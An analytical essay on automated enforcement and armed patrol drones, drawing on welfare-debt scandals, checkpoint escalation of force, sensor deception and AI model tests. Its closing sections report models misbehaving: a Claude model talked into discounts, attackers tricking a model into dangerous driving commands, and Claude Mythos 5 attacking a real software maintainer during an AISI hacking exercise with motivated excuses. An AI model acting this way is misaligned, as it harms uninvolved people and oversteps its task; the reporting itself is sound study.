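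That would have been feasible. Because 85 percent of MiDAS's findings were wrong, a random sample of 20 would on average have contained 17 false accusations, and one employee could have checked the sample within days. But the agencies had little motive to check. Escher and colleagues cite later assessments of Robodebt that traced its careless design to a wish to be tough on welfare and cut government spending. When a program reports large savings, the people who run it also have little reason to doubt it.

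Correcting the error was also less automatic than making it. People had been given debts without registering, but according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025), they had to register by March 6, 2026, or lose any right to compensation from the new agreement. The defense of uniform errors is weakest for physical force, because an agency can refund a fine with interest but can't undo the harm from pepper spray or a broken wrist. If an armed drone makes such an error, correcting it can only protect the next person, and only if somebody grounds the whole fleet after the first error.

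Hartzog and colleagues argue that any automated system should keep some human slowness. If an agency automates the detection of offenses, people should review what the machine flags, and if the agency also automates the penalty, people should run the appeals. According to Robohub, the law professor Harry Surden made a related point at the conference where the speed-limit experiment was first presented. Drawing on the example of websites that remove videos automatically, he argued that appealing should be as easy as having something taken down.

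Michigan law now bars the state's unemployment agency from finding that someone lied solely because a computer spotted a discrepancy. An employee must examine the facts and decide independently. An agency could also have someone outside the program check 20 random cases each week. If more than two were wrong, the software would stop issuing penalties until someone found out why, so the pause wouldn't depend on anyone's willingness to admit a mistake.

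## When people deceive the system or its sensors misread them

Robodebt and MiDAS worked from records, but a patrol drone has to work out what a stranger is doing while he stands in front of it, and he may be confused or lying. The closest thing to a field trial of an escalation ladder under those conditions was its use by American troops at checkpoints and in convoys in Iraq and Afghanistan. These were humans in wartime who could skip steps when a threat was obvious, so the procedure was not entirely fixed. But it shows what can happen when people use a set series of warnings to decide who is dangerous.

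### Escalation of force at checkpoints

The military calls the procedure "escalation of force." Randall Bagwell, an Army lawyer who had served in Iraq, traced its history in The Army Lawyer (2008). The procedure began as a tool for riots and peacekeeping. If a crowd threw stones, soldiers would shout at it, show their weapons, shove people back, fire a warning shot and finally shoot to kill. The crowd was plainly hostile, and soldiers followed the steps only to decide how much force to use against it.

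In Iraq the soldiers' problem was knowing whom to use force against, because insurgents dressed like everybody else and some of them drove car bombs. So in 2005 the command there gave the steps a second job, which was to find out whether an approaching driver was hostile at all. A version for this purpose appears in Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *Tackling Tough Calls* (2016):

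1. Shout, signal by hand or sound an air horn.
2. Shock the driver with a spotlight or a dazzling laser.
3. Show a weapon and the intention to use it.
4. Take a split-second look and reconsider whether this is a threat.
5. Shoot to disable or eliminate the threat.

Procedures varied by unit. Sergeant Graham Phillips, an Iraq veteran, told the clinic that his unit pointed a laser at the road in front of the car, then at the windshield. Next, the unit fired a warning shot to the side, a shot into the engine block and finally a shot through the windshield.

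In a riot, soldiers identified the threat first and then went through the ladder's steps. At a checkpoint, they took a driver's failure to respond to those steps as a large part of the evidence that he was a threat. In the notation used earlier, the ladder now helped to produce the estimate of *r* as well as supplying the limit *c*(*r*). An Army lawyer told the clinic how soldiers interpreted a car that kept speeding after a warning shot: "they know my rules, they are purposefully violating them."

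Many drivers had noticed nothing and did not know the rules. The clinic interviewed about 50 soldiers, veterans and other experts, who recalled drivers who were drunk, on the phone or without their glasses, and others who had the radio on or faulty brakes. One driver was rushing a pregnant woman to the hospital. The warnings were often poor. Soldiers shouted in English, and warning shots ricocheted or hit people, according to Stars and Stripes' *U.S. seeks to reduce civilian deaths at Iraq checkpoints* (2006).

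Roadblocks sometimes lacked basic equipment too. On March 4, 2005, soldiers at a roadblock in Baghdad killed Nicola Calipari, an Italian intelligence officer who was taking a freed hostage to the airport. The Army's written procedures for ordinary checkpoints included an alert line, a warning line and a stop line, with signs and barriers to slow cars, but did not cover this type of roadblock. Human Rights Watch (2005), citing the military's investigation, reported that the unit had put out no warning signs or speed bumps and was following informal habits passed on by earlier units. The investigation exonerated the soldiers and recommended that troops consider what a driver would see.

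### The casualties, and what changed

The Pentagon's lessons-learned office, Joint and Coalition Operational Analysis, counted more than 500 civilian casualties from these encounters in Iraq in the first half of 2005 (*Reducing and Mitigating Civilian Casualties*, 2013). A military briefing that Macdonald (2006) described for Reuters put deaths at about seven a week in 2005, or about 350 over the year. Deaths fell to four a week in January 2006 and one a week by June.

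Few of the people whom soldiers warned or shot seem to have been attackers. An intelligence source told Macdonald that less than 2 percent of about 4,000 encounters in 2005 involved an actual threat, but Reuters couldn't confirm either number. The Afghan evidence is firmer. Between the summer of 2009 and March 2010, troops killed 30 Afghans and wounded 80 in 95 shootings from convoys and checkpoints. Oppel (2010) reported in *Tighter Rules Fail to Stem Deaths of Innocent Afghans at Checkpoints* that General Stanley McChrystal, the American and NATO commander, said that to his knowledge none of the victims had proved to be a threat. In the longer version of his remarks in Talking Points Memo's *Candor*, he also said that none of the vehicles had contained a suicide bomb or weapons and that many had contained families.

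None of the 95 shootings involved an attacker, but this doesn't show that attackers never came. The warnings may have turned some back, and the military may have recorded those who got through as enemy attacks rather than as escalation of force. Some certainly came in Iraq, where a gunner near Fallujah fired on a car in March 2006 that turned out to be full of explosives. Lieutenant General Peter Chiarelli, the second-ranking American commander there, told Stars and Stripes that many people would have died if the soldiers hadn't reacted.

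Chiarelli still wanted fewer shootings because he thought each one made new insurgents. He ordered senior commanders to investigate every serious casualty. Troops received lasers to get drivers' attention without firing, and the military made training videos explaining that an erratic driver might be a distracted mother with a car full of children. Chiarelli also asked soldiers to count the people in each car, since suicide bombers almost always drove alone. The Guardian's *Bloody month for Baghdad* (2006) also reported the fall from seven deaths a week to one, and credited changes in how troops ran the checkpoints.

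Bagwell gives much of the credit to the warning steps, because they gave soldiers a chance to discover that most people approaching them were harmless. This counts in the ladder's favor, since a soldier who has to sound a horn and flash a light before firing has a few more seconds to notice children in the back seat. But the military changed its training, equipment and investigations at around the same time, and Iraqi drivers may have learned to keep their distance, so nobody can say how much the steps achieved.

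Progress in Afghanistan was slower. Joint and Coalition Operational Analysis found that the lessons from Iraq didn't appear to have reached the troops there. McChrystal's new rules helped cut deaths from air attacks by more than a third in 2009, but the checkpoint and convoy shootings continued. *Shootings of Afghans on Rise at Checkpoints* (Oppel, 2010) reports that these shootings had killed 28 civilians and wounded 43 by early May 2010, compared with 8 and 29 in the same period of 2009. Under new guidelines, troops were to ask village elders for help adapting the procedures to each area, to build checkpoints with more room, and to practice drills in which the right answer was to disengage.

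The United Nations counted these civilian deaths from escalation of force in Afghanistan:

| Year | Civilians killed |
|---|---|
| 2008 | 41 |
| 2009 | 36 |
| 2010 | 45 |
| 2011 | 38 |
| 2012 | 14 |
| 2013 | 31 |

The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic compiled the count, which includes shootings by Afghan forces and is not adjusted for the number of troops or the amount of fighting. The low figure for 2012 is therefore weak evidence that the guidelines worked, especially since deaths more than doubled the next year.

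Bagwell wanted the Army to replace the ladder with judgment about threats. He argued that the word "escalation" leads soldiers to think each measure must fail before they may try the next. He proposed that a soldier get the driver's attention, communicate what the driver should do, and then decide, using any signals in any order. Because these signals hurt nobody, the soldier could start at the slightest suspicion. If the driver turned out to be a threat, the soldier would go straight to a suitable level of force. No trial supported the proposal. Like the ladder, much of it also depends on having enough distance between the soldier and the car to leave time for a decision.

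### How much an ignored warning proves

A hypothetical example shows why so many harmless people can end up at the top of an escalation ladder. Suppose 100,000 people approach a checkpoint and 1 in 500, or 200 people, are attackers. An alarm that catches 95 percent of the attackers but also flags 5 percent of everyone else would flag 190 attackers and 4,990 harmless people.

The alarm flags 190 attackers and 4,990 harmless people, so 3.7 percent of the people it flags are attackers. The alarm is good by most standards, but harmless people are so common that the small share it flags outnumbers the attackers, even though it catches nearly all of them.

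Now the guards warn everyone whom the alarm has flagged. Suppose 90 percent of the attackers ignore the warning, and so do 10 percent of the harmless people. That leaves 171 attackers and 499 others, so a person who has ignored one warning is an attacker about 26 percent of the time. In general,

odds after the warning = odds before × *P*(ignores it, if an attacker) / *P*(ignores it, if harmless).

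Here the fraction is 0.9 / 0.1, so one ignored warning multiplies the odds by nine.

A second ignored warning would multiply the odds by nine again only if ignoring the first had no bearing on ignoring the second. The designer of a script may assume this, but a deaf man misses the second shout for the same reason as the first, and faulty brakes are still faulty 20 meters down the road. If everybody who ignored the first warning is bound to ignore the others, the later warnings don't change the odds.

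| Warnings ignored | Chance of an attacker if each warning is fresh evidence | Chance if the same cause explains every failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.7% | 3.7% |
| 1 | 26% | 26% |
| 2 | 76% | 26% |
| 3 | 97% | 26% |

A soldier who has watched a car ignore three warnings may feel as sure as the middle column suggests, even when the right-hand column is closer to the truth. A script has the same flaw because it escalates after each failed warning, whatever the reason for the failure.

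A different kind of signal can provide new evidence. If most of the harmless people who missed a shout couldn't hear it, a light will reach nearly all of them, and those who ignore both signals are much more likely to be attackers. Flying around to flash its lamp in front of the man therefore gave the rail-yard drone more information than a third spoken order could have.

Better signs and barriers also help. If they cut the share of harmless people who ignore the first warning from 10 percent to 2 percent, only about 100 of them reach the next step instead of 499. The chance that someone who ignores the warning is an attacker then rises to 63 percent. Cones, lasers and Arabic signs are all ways to get more harmless people to heed the warning, and an agency can use them with or without an escalation ladder.

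Whether 26 percent is enough to justify shooting depends on what is at stake. Suppose each attacker would kill ten people. Shooting all 670 people who ignored the warning would kill 499 harmless people and prevent 1,710 deaths. A commander could make roughly that case for the soldiers if there were no other way to stop a car, but a barrier can also stop one. The case is much weaker for a drone in an empty rail yard, because most trespassers there would do nothing worse than trespass and the drone has no life of its own to protect.

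The argument so far assumes that attackers ignore warnings. An attacker who knows the escalation steps will slow down when told to, wave, and drive up to the soldiers before setting off the bomb. If only 2 percent of attackers ignored the warning while 10 percent of harmless people still did, about 4 attackers and 499 others would reach the next step. Ignoring a warning would then be a sign of innocence, and nearly all the force would fall on confused people. Defenders of fixed policies want cities to publish them so that people know what to expect, but attackers would learn the same thing. Keeping the steps secret would help only a little, since anyone can learn them by watching a checkpoint for a morning.

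### Boxes, fir trees and copied plates

An attacker can deceive the escalation ladder by obeying until the last moment, or he can deceive the sensors. In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger who writes about military technology, describes a test of a robot meant to detect approaching people. Engineers working with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, spent six days training it while Marines walked around it. Then the engineers parked it in the middle of a traffic circle and challenged eight Marines to touch it undetected.

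All eight people evaded detection by the software. Two somersaulted for 300 meters, two crept up under a cardboard box, giggling the whole way, and another dressed as a fir tree. The software had learned to recognize people walking, and its training included no examples of somersaulting.

No escalation table could have helped, because there is no *r* to look up when the software detects no person. Almost any human guard would have been suspicious of a giggling box. The Marines weren't engineers, and they only had to guess what the software would recognize as a person.

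A picture can make a machine detect an object that isn't there. *Address Behaviour Vulnerabilities in the Next Generation of Autonomous Robots* (Colledanchise, 2021) reports that a commercial image-recognition service labeled a printed picture of a fire extinguisher as a fire extinguisher with 94 percent confidence. An arsonist could use such a picture to hide the theft of the real extinguisher from a security robot.

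These tricks help people escape notice. A worse kind makes the system punish somebody else. Drivers who want to avoid tolls and speeding fines sometimes copy the number plate of another car, ideally one of the same make and color. The camera reads the copied plate correctly and the program applies the correct rule, but the fine goes to the owner of the other car.

A misreading can produce the same result even when nobody is trying to deceive the system. In 2021 a couple in Surrey, England, received a fine for driving in a bus lane in Bath, a city they hadn't visited. The camera had photographed a woman walking in the lane in a T-shirt that said "KNITTER," and the system had read the word as their van's plate, KN19 TER.

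Sensor errors and deception look much alike to the person who receives the notice, but they differ for whoever has to fix the system. The rate of sensor errors stays fairly steady as long as conditions do, so engineers can measure it on a random sample and expect a similar rate next month. Deceivers look for the cases where the system fails, and they adapt to repairs. A program that checked whether each photograph contained a vehicle would have caught the T-shirt error, and it would keep catching errors of that kind. If the program also compared the car's make and color with the official record, people who copy plates would take more care to choose a matching car.

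The same goes for the alarm in the example. Its 5 percent false alarm rate applies to ordinary people, who aren't trying to fool it. Its 95 percent catch rate applies to attackers, and will hold only until they find a way to fool it. Colledanchise also separates deliberate attacks on robots from accidental ones, and expects accidents to be more common because robots will have more careless users than enemies.

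### When nobody is lying

In 2003, a Patriot missile battery misclassified a British Tornado jet as a missile that homes in on radar and shot it down. The British inquiry found that the computer's criteria for recognizing such missiles were very broad, because they had to cover the many types in use around the world. The jet's flight path met those criteria as it descended toward its base. Its electronic identification signal, which should have marked it as friendly, had probably failed.

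Narrower criteria, fitted to the missiles that Iraq was likely to have, might have excluded the jet, but they would also have made it easier for an unfamiliar missile to get through. The designer of a patrol drone faces the same choice when deciding how closely an object must resemble a gun before the software classifies it as one. With a stricter test, the software would misclassify fewer phones as guns but miss more disguised guns.

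In October 2025, AI gun-detection software at a school near Baltimore flagged a student's bag of Doritos as a gun. Reviewers in the district's security office canceled the alert, but the principal didn't know that and reported a gun to the school's police officer, who called for help. Police arrived and handcuffed the student at gunpoint. Human review had caught the error but didn't prevent the armed response, because the correction didn't reach the police.

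### Hoax calls and toy guns

Officers relying on their own judgment have killed people because they were deceived or misread what they saw. In December 2017, Tyler Barriss called the police in Wichita, Kansas, from Los Angeles and said he had shot his father and was holding the rest of his family hostage. He gave an address that he believed belonged to someone in an online gaming dispute. Andrew Finch, who lived there and had nothing to do with the dispute, came to the door to see why there were lights outside. Within seconds, an officer across the street shot and killed Finch, who was unarmed, thinking he was reaching for a gun.

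Because of Barriss's lie, the officer expected a murderer. When Finch lowered his hands, which means very little when a man opens his own front door, the officer misread the movement as an attack. The first step of the Critical Decision-Making Model is to collect information, and most of the information here was false. An armed drone would have been no better placed if its software had used the caller's story in estimating the threat.

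In November 2014, a man in Cleveland, Ohio, called the police about someone pointing a pistol at people in a park. He said the pistol was "probably fake" and the person was probably a juvenile, but the dispatcher didn't pass on either remark to the officers. An officer shot Tamir Rice, who was 12 and had a replica pistol, within about two seconds of arriving.

A child playing with a replica pistol is not trying to deceive anyone, but the pistol still puts him in the top row of an escalation table. If the table only sets the maximum force allowed, it then permits any level of force. Police shot Tamir Rice within two seconds of arriving. A script that required the officers to stop at a distance, give an order and wait for an answer would have taken longer than that, and Rice might have put the toy down. The same delay makes scripts work badly against a real gunman.

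Colledanchise invents an even harder case. The police send a drone armed with a Taser to look around an abandoned building after a report of trespassers, who are playing a game with replica guns. The drone detects a woman shooting at a man, classifies the scene as a murder, and fires the Taser at her. A better camera wouldn't prevent this mistake, because the scene does look like a murder. The clues come from before and after the shot. The caller had reported trespassing, not gunfire, and a man hit by a real rifle doesn't usually get up afterward.

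A system that weighs the whole scene can use clues that a system classifying a single gesture would miss. This is the best argument for using contextual judgment to handle accidents and stage props, but it is much less convincing when the misleading evidence comes in words.

### Whether judgment can detect a lie

*Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (2006), by Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo, combined the results of experiments in which more than 24,000 participants watched or listened to others, without special equipment, and judged whether they were lying. The participants were right 54 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. They correctly identified 47 percent of the lies and 61 percent of the true statements. People whose work involves catching liars, such as police officers, did no better than others.

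A guard's feeling that someone is lying is weak evidence of an attack. People judged liars to be lying 47 percent of the time and honest people to be lying 39 percent of the time. Under the formula for warnings, the guard's feeling therefore multiplies the odds of an attack by 0.47 / 0.39, or about 1.2. For a flagged person in the invented example, this would raise the chance of an attack from 3.7 to 4.4 percent, while one ignored warning raised it to 26 percent.

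Most of the experiments took place in laboratories, where the liars had little to lose and the listeners usually couldn't check anything. An officer can catch a lie by asking for a name and looking it up, but a fixed procedure could require the same check.

Checkpoint soldiers trusted their feelings too, because the fourth step of the escalation ladder left them to decide from a split-second look. Inkstick's *How Feelings Make Military Checkpoints More Dangerous* summarizes Thomas Gregory's study of 154 declassified incident reports. Soldiers often wrote about bad feelings and gut instincts, even when the form asked only for facts. People died after avoiding eye contact or drifting into the wrong lane, and being a man of fighting age was enough to make troops uneasy. In more than three-quarters of the cases, investigators concluded that the soldiers had followed the rules.

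Those rules let soldiers fire at anyone who showed "hostile intent," which is a loose standard. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic blamed its vagueness for some of the deaths, because it defined intent by an "imminent" threat that didn't have to be immediate. Gregory's reports can't show how often a gut feeling stopped a soldier from shooting, since nobody writes an incident report about a car that drove through safely. Still, they are poor evidence for trusting quick impressions, and they make it hard to blame the ladder alone for the checkpoint deaths, because the soldiers' judgment was as crude as the warnings.

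Learned models have their own weakness, in that people can talk them into things. In 2025 Anthropic let a Claude model run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. Customers persuaded it to hand out discount codes and reduce prices it had already quoted. It also gave some items away, including a bag of chips and a tungsten cube. When an employee pointed out that a staff discount made little sense because nearly all the customers were Anthropic employees, the model announced that it would end the discounts, but it resumed them within days.

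Anthropic gave a language model a business to run without training it to resist hagglers. The experiment is weak evidence about the everyday reliability of current models, because the model is now old, the stakes were small, and a shop assistant has reasons to be obliging that a guard doesn't. But it shows that customers can talk a model into lowering its prices, which can't happen with a fixed price list. Researchers have also found that crafted instructions can mislead robots run by language models.

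A separate ceiling would still limit any force that someone talked the model into proposing. But most people who confront a guard want less force, and a ceiling would not stop them from talking the model into opening the gate.

One remedy is for the system to act at once on unconfirmed claims that would lower the level of force, but to wait for another source to confirm claims that would raise it. Under this rule, Graham's friend could have helped him by mentioning his diabetes. Barriss's telephone call could still have sent officers to the house in Wichita, but it couldn't by itself have led a machine to treat Finch as a murderer. But the rule would delay the use of greater force when a frightened caller is telling the truth. In a school shooting, people could die because of that delay, and an attacker who shouted that he was only a student would also gain time.

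In the rail yard, the rule does little harm even when someone lies. A trespasser with perfect hearing could point to his ear and shake his head, and the drone would treat him as deaf and light an arrow toward the gate. The lie does no harm if he then leaves. If he stays, the drone can keep the trains stopped and call a guard, who may be no better at telling whether he is deaf but can walk him to the gate.

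## How well AI models judge, and what police evidence says about them

Most of the evidence about limiting force comes from human officers and soldiers, but a drone running a learned model would have different strengths and weaknesses from a human guard.

| | Police officer | Machine running a learned model |
|---|---|---|
| Fear and fatigue | Can push force up, especially late in a shift | Has neither, though a dirty lens can spoil its view |
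| Self-defense | May use force to save his own life | Has no life to save |
| Training | Seems to fade within months | Lasts until the next update, which may change other behavior too |
| Mistakes | Vary from one officer to the next | Tend to be the same in every copy |
| Eyesight | Seldom misreads a plain scene in good light | May misread a scene that any passerby would understand |
| A written limit | Works if supervisors enforce it | Separate code can block the forbidden act |

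Some findings about people apply to machines better than others. The checkpoint arithmetic applies completely, because the chance that someone who ignores a shouted warning is an attacker depends on who ignores such warnings, regardless of whether a person or a machine gives them. The findings on police courses apply only in part, since machines have no temper to control. Bans on particular acts, such as shooting at cars, probably apply well, because software can enforce them.

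Police use-of-force figures also make a poor benchmark for machines, because they include force that officers used to protect themselves. A drone that used force as often as the officers it replaced would be using too much, even if all of those officers had acted properly.

### One mistake in two thousand drones

If a city's 2,000 officers each deal with ten people a night and misjudge 1 person in 100, they will make an average of 200 mistakes in 20,000 encounters. If the officers err independently, the nightly total has a standard deviation of √(20,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 14. The total will be between roughly 170 and 230 on 19 nights out of 20.

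Now suppose that 2,000 drones with the same average error rate replace them. All of them run one model, so a condition that confuses one drone is likely to confuse others. For *N* encounters with error rate *p*, where the errors in any two encounters have a correlation of *ρ*, the standard deviation of the total is

√(*Np*(1 − *p*)(1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*)).

A correlation of only 0.01 between mistakes raises the standard deviation of the nightly total from 14 to about 200. If *ρ* is 1, the drones make no mistakes on 99 nights, then misjudge all 20,000 people on the hundredth, when it snows for the first time. The average is still 200 mistakes a night, but no city has enough doctors to rinse pepper spray from 20,000 people's eyes in one night.

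Shared errors can also fall repeatedly on the same people. Suppose a woman has a tremor that 1 officer in 20 would mistake for struggling. If she meets ten officers in a year, she can expect to be misjudged about once every two years, and the chance that all ten misjudge her is about 1 in 10 trillion. The drones all use the same model, so if it misreads her tremor every time, every drone in the city will misjudge her.

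However, a tester who finds the fault in one drone has found it in all of them. Whether testers will find it depends on what kinds of mistakes the models make. None of the tests described here used a deployed enforcement machine, but several examined abilities that such a machine would need.

### Pictures that are easy for people

The best current models answer simple questions about pictures correctly most of the time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, more than half of which include a picture. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a scene have no steam rising from them. The questions come in sets of four close variants, and each model answered each question six times.

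The five best models got 96 to 98 percent right on a single try. The researchers then estimated how often a model would answer all four variants correctly four times each, for sixteen correct answers out of sixteen. The same five models averaged 85.8 percent on that measure.

The figures for the top model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, show what kind of mistakes lie behind the gap:

| What the model has to do | If its mistakes were random | Actual result |
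|---|---|---|
| Answer a question correctly once | 97.8% | 97.8% |
| Answer the same question correctly four times | 91.5% | 97.5% |
| Answer four variants correctly four times each | 70% | 92.4% |

The figures in the middle column come from multiplication (0.978⁴ is 0.915, and 0.978¹⁶ is about 0.70). The model did much better than these figures because its mistakes were hardly random. It got a few questions wrong nearly every time and the rest right nearly every time. Other models were less consistent. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model always missed.

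If GPT-6.2 Astra ran a fleet of drones and one misread a scene, looking at the same picture three more times would almost never correct the mistake, and 2,000 other drones would misread the scene too.

A second opinion from another company's model may help less than expected. In one set of questions about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. Of the 108 answers to that variant, 78 were wrong, compared with 11 wrong answers across the other three variants combined. The models came from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, so models developed separately still made the same mistake. A ceiling and a learned model could therefore both misjudge the same person, even if they rely on different companies' software.

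An AI judge sorted the wrong answers by cause and attributed 73 percent of them to visual perception. The most common visual errors were misjudging a position, direction or path (31 percent of wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23 percent). About a sixth of the failures involved something partly hidden. A patrol drone needs to get these things right because it has to work out which way an object is pointing, how many people are present, and what a half-closed hand is holding.

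More time to reason does little to improve how AI models interpret images. When Google's Gemini 4 Carbon used high effort instead of low, its score for consistent answers rose by 42.4 points on mathematical and symbolic tasks, but by only 3.1 points on vision. A drone that can't clearly identify a dark object would probably gain more from viewing it from the other side than from reasoning longer.

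Volunteers and staff who tried the original version of each question alone, usually taking about a minute, got 90.8 percent right, which is below the best models' score on one try. That comparison means little, though, because Kelly and colleagues chose questions that some model had failed and that at least three of four people had solved. The pattern of mistakes is more useful. In the larger pool of candidate questions, people did best with pictures and worst with logic and arithmetic, while the models did best with mathematics and worst with pictures. So a human supervisor may well catch what a model misses if she sees the picture herself and has time to look at it.

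A larger test, *HumanSightBench* (2026), supports the same conclusion. It gave current models 2,876 short questions about pictures and found consistent weaknesses on tasks that are easy for people.

*Humanity's First Exam* deliberately uses difficult scenes, so it overstates how often models fail on ordinary ones. But it also omits some difficulties of real enforcement, because its pictures are still and nobody in them is disguised. Updates can change a model's results substantially. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 met the sixteen-answer standard 49.7 percent of the time, and version 5.2 met it 73.7 percent. Despite this improvement, a city that had tested its drones with the older version would know little about how they would perform with the newer one.

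### Applying a rule and applying a standard

Learned models can follow written law very closely once somebody has established the facts. Eric Posner, a law professor at the University of Chicago, and Shivam Saran, an independent researcher, gave models two cases that US federal judges had already decided in experiments.

The first was a war-crimes appeal. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) varied whether the defendant was remorseful or contemptuous, which was legally irrelevant, and whether an earlier ruling favored upholding or reversing his conviction. When he was remorseful and the earlier ruling favored conviction, OpenAI's GPT-4o upheld the conviction in all 25 runs, while only about 40 percent of the judges did. Law students had behaved much more like the model. Posner and Saran tried to prompt GPT-4o to decide like an experienced judge but failed.

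The second case bears on the choice between rules and standards. In Posner and Saran (2026), *Silicon Formalism*, a woman has been badly hurt in a car crash, and a court must decide whether Kansas or Nebraska law governs her compensation. Her losses for pain and suffering come to $750,000, but Kansas law caps such awards at $250,000. If the court is in Wyoming, it must follow a rule and apply the law of the state where the crash happened. If it is in South Dakota, it follows a standard and applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. The designers of the original experiment took that to mean the state where both people lived.

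GPT-5 chose the expected law in all 200 runs, under both the rule and the standard. The 61 judges chose it 52 percent of the time, somewhat more often under the rule than under the standard. Only 31 percent of the judges applied the cap, but 46 percent would have if they had all chosen the expected law. They may have been reluctant to cut an injured woman's award.

GPT-5 had a perfect score, but Posner and Saran doubt that every departure from the expected answer was an error. South Dakota's standard lists several connections to weigh and leaves room for exceptions. One judge chose Kansas because the crash, the car rental and all the medical treatment had taken place there, which is a respectable argument. GPT-5 never made such a choice and applied the standard as though it were a rule.

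A model that ignores whether a trespasser is likable would work well under a ceiling on force, and would be less likely to go easy on people in business suits. But a department that wrote "use reasonable force" in the hope of getting flexible decisions might end up with a fixed answer for each kind of case. That would amount to an escalation ladder without its main advantage, because no council would have seen it or voted on it.

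Results from the other models show that averages can mislead. GPT-4.1 always applied the law of the state where the two people lived, so it was right in every run under the standard and wrong in every run under the rule. Overall, it reached the expected answer half the time. An agency that looked only at the overall score might wrongly conclude that the model was erratic and try to make it more consistent.

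Posner and Saran also point out that running a model repeatedly is like asking one person the same question repeatedly, so their 200 runs are not equivalent to 200 judges agreeing. Both cases also came as written files with nearly all the facts settled, which a drone above a rail yard doesn't have.

### Constitutions for robots

In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tested written principles on questions closer to physical work. They use "constitution" to mean a set of rules in ordinary language placed at the start of a model's instructions. They built a test called ASIMOV, partly from pictures of homes and offices and partly from American hospital records of injuries. Each question gives the model a situation and an instruction, such as leaving a kitchen with the stove on, and the model must judge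 whether the instruction is undesirable. The score is how often its answers match people's.

In half of the trials the researchers told the model to reverse its ideas of good and bad, while still obeying any constitution it had. This imitates a model whose values have gone wrong. These are some of the results for Gemini 1.5 Pro:

| Constitution | Agreement with people | Agreement with reversed values |
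|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% |
| Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics | 85.1% | 65.1% |
| Two lines on what a good person would do, amended once | 88.8% | 61.3% |
| 128 detailed rules, amended ten times | 87.7% | 80.9% |

The short standard did at least as well as the 128 rules with a well-behaved model, but the detailed rules did much better when the model's values were reversed. A rule against leaving a fenced area means the same thing whatever the model's values, while an appeal to what a good person would do relies on the judgment that has gone wrong. Detailed rules therefore look most valuable as insurance against a bad model, though nobody knows in advance whether they will need it.

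The test probably overstates the protection a constitution provides, since a model that had really gone wrong might not follow its constitution so closely. The benefit of having any constitution is also uncertain, because the model without one had to judge whether an instruction was undesirable, which is a vaguer question than whether it broke the rules, as the other models were asked. The best scores are partly due to luck, because the researchers compared 339 constitutions.

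Asimov's laws forbid a robot to harm people or let them come to harm, then require it to obey orders and protect itself. On the hospital cases, the laws lowered Gemini's score from 89.7 to 87.6 percent but raised the score of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo from 90.6 to 92.0 percent. With only 163 human-labeled answers in that part of the test, neither change is strong evidence of an effect.

Sermanet and colleagues also had a model repair rules automatically. The model generated a case in which a rule gave the wrong answer, amended the rule to handle that case, and repeated the process. For instance, Asimov's first law could stop a robot surgeon from making a lifesaving cut, so the amended version refers to minimizing harm. After ten rounds the rules tended to be wordy and general. Hart might have expected this, because each exception needed new general words, and "minimize harm" is a standard. The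 repairs often helped, but after ten rounds the score for Asimov's laws had fallen from 85.1 percent to 81.5 percent.

In a live demonstration over a video call, the model correctly refused to let someone use a knife on a human hand. It also wrongly refused to let someone cut a banana, because its rules protected fragile items and it counted a banana as one. The rule was sensible, but the model misjudged what it covered. Software that estimates a person's resistance could make the same kind of error by counting a stiff arm as resistance.

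A separate check on the model's proposals did fairly well in a small trial. Gemini 1.5 Pro had to decide whether to block seven dangerous driving commands that attackers had tricked another model into issuing. It got five right with no rules or special prompting, and all seven with some constitutions. This supports putting such a check between the model and the spray, although seven cases are very few and Gemini 1.5 Pro is now several generations old.

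### Saying that an attack is wrong and carrying it out

In all these tests the model only had to give a verdict. In *As an AI Language Model, "Yes I Would Recommend Calling the Police"*, an early study of policing decisions, Jain and colleagues (2024) showed models surveillance videos and asked whether a crime was happening and whether to call the police. The models' answers to the two questions were inconsistent. Gemini and Claude recommended calling the police for around 40 percent of the videos that showed no crime.

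The researchers tried to explain the recommendations by the time of day, the neighborhood, and the skin tone and gender of the people on screen, but more than 60 percent of the variation remained unexplained. Clothing, faces or objects might account for some of it, so the decisions weren't necessarily random, but a resident could hardly have predicted them. Those models are long out of date, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones.

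A more serious gap between a model's opinion and its action appeared in July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI systems, was running hacking exercises with Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The model attacked real people outside the exercise. It submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) reported that no real-world harm resulted.

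Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the incident with simulated tools. In a long task, such a model works partly from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers edited that summary to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise, and then did one of two things:

- They asked the model directly about the situation. After about four edits, it usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise.
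- They let the model carry on with its task. It attacked in every run they observed, even after 16 edits.

Mythos 5 still attacked in 3 of 25 runs when the researchers also added a section telling it not to. With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3 to 31 percent. Six of the seven models in the experiment, including two from OpenAI, often attacked in circumstances where they said attacking would harm real people. This result depended somewhat on the wording of the question, and the pattern was clear in only three models when the researchers asked just whether the maintainer was real.

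The models' reasoning contained some poor excuses. Mythos 5 noticed that the project included a file of instructions for AI coding tools and often concluded that the maintainer must be an AI, though many human programmers use such tools. Every excuse that Järviniemi and colleagues classed as clearly invalid favored the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, a pattern they call motivated reasoning. In many other runs, the models attacked without considering harm to real people.

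A hacking exercise is very different from patrolling a rail yard. AISI had also switched off the usual safeguards against cyberattacks and replayed a situation where the model had already misbehaved. So a city can't use the rates to estimate how often a patrol drone would go wrong. But a drone ordered to clear a yard would have a task to finish and a person in the way, and the experiment shows that a model in that position may find reasons to carry on.

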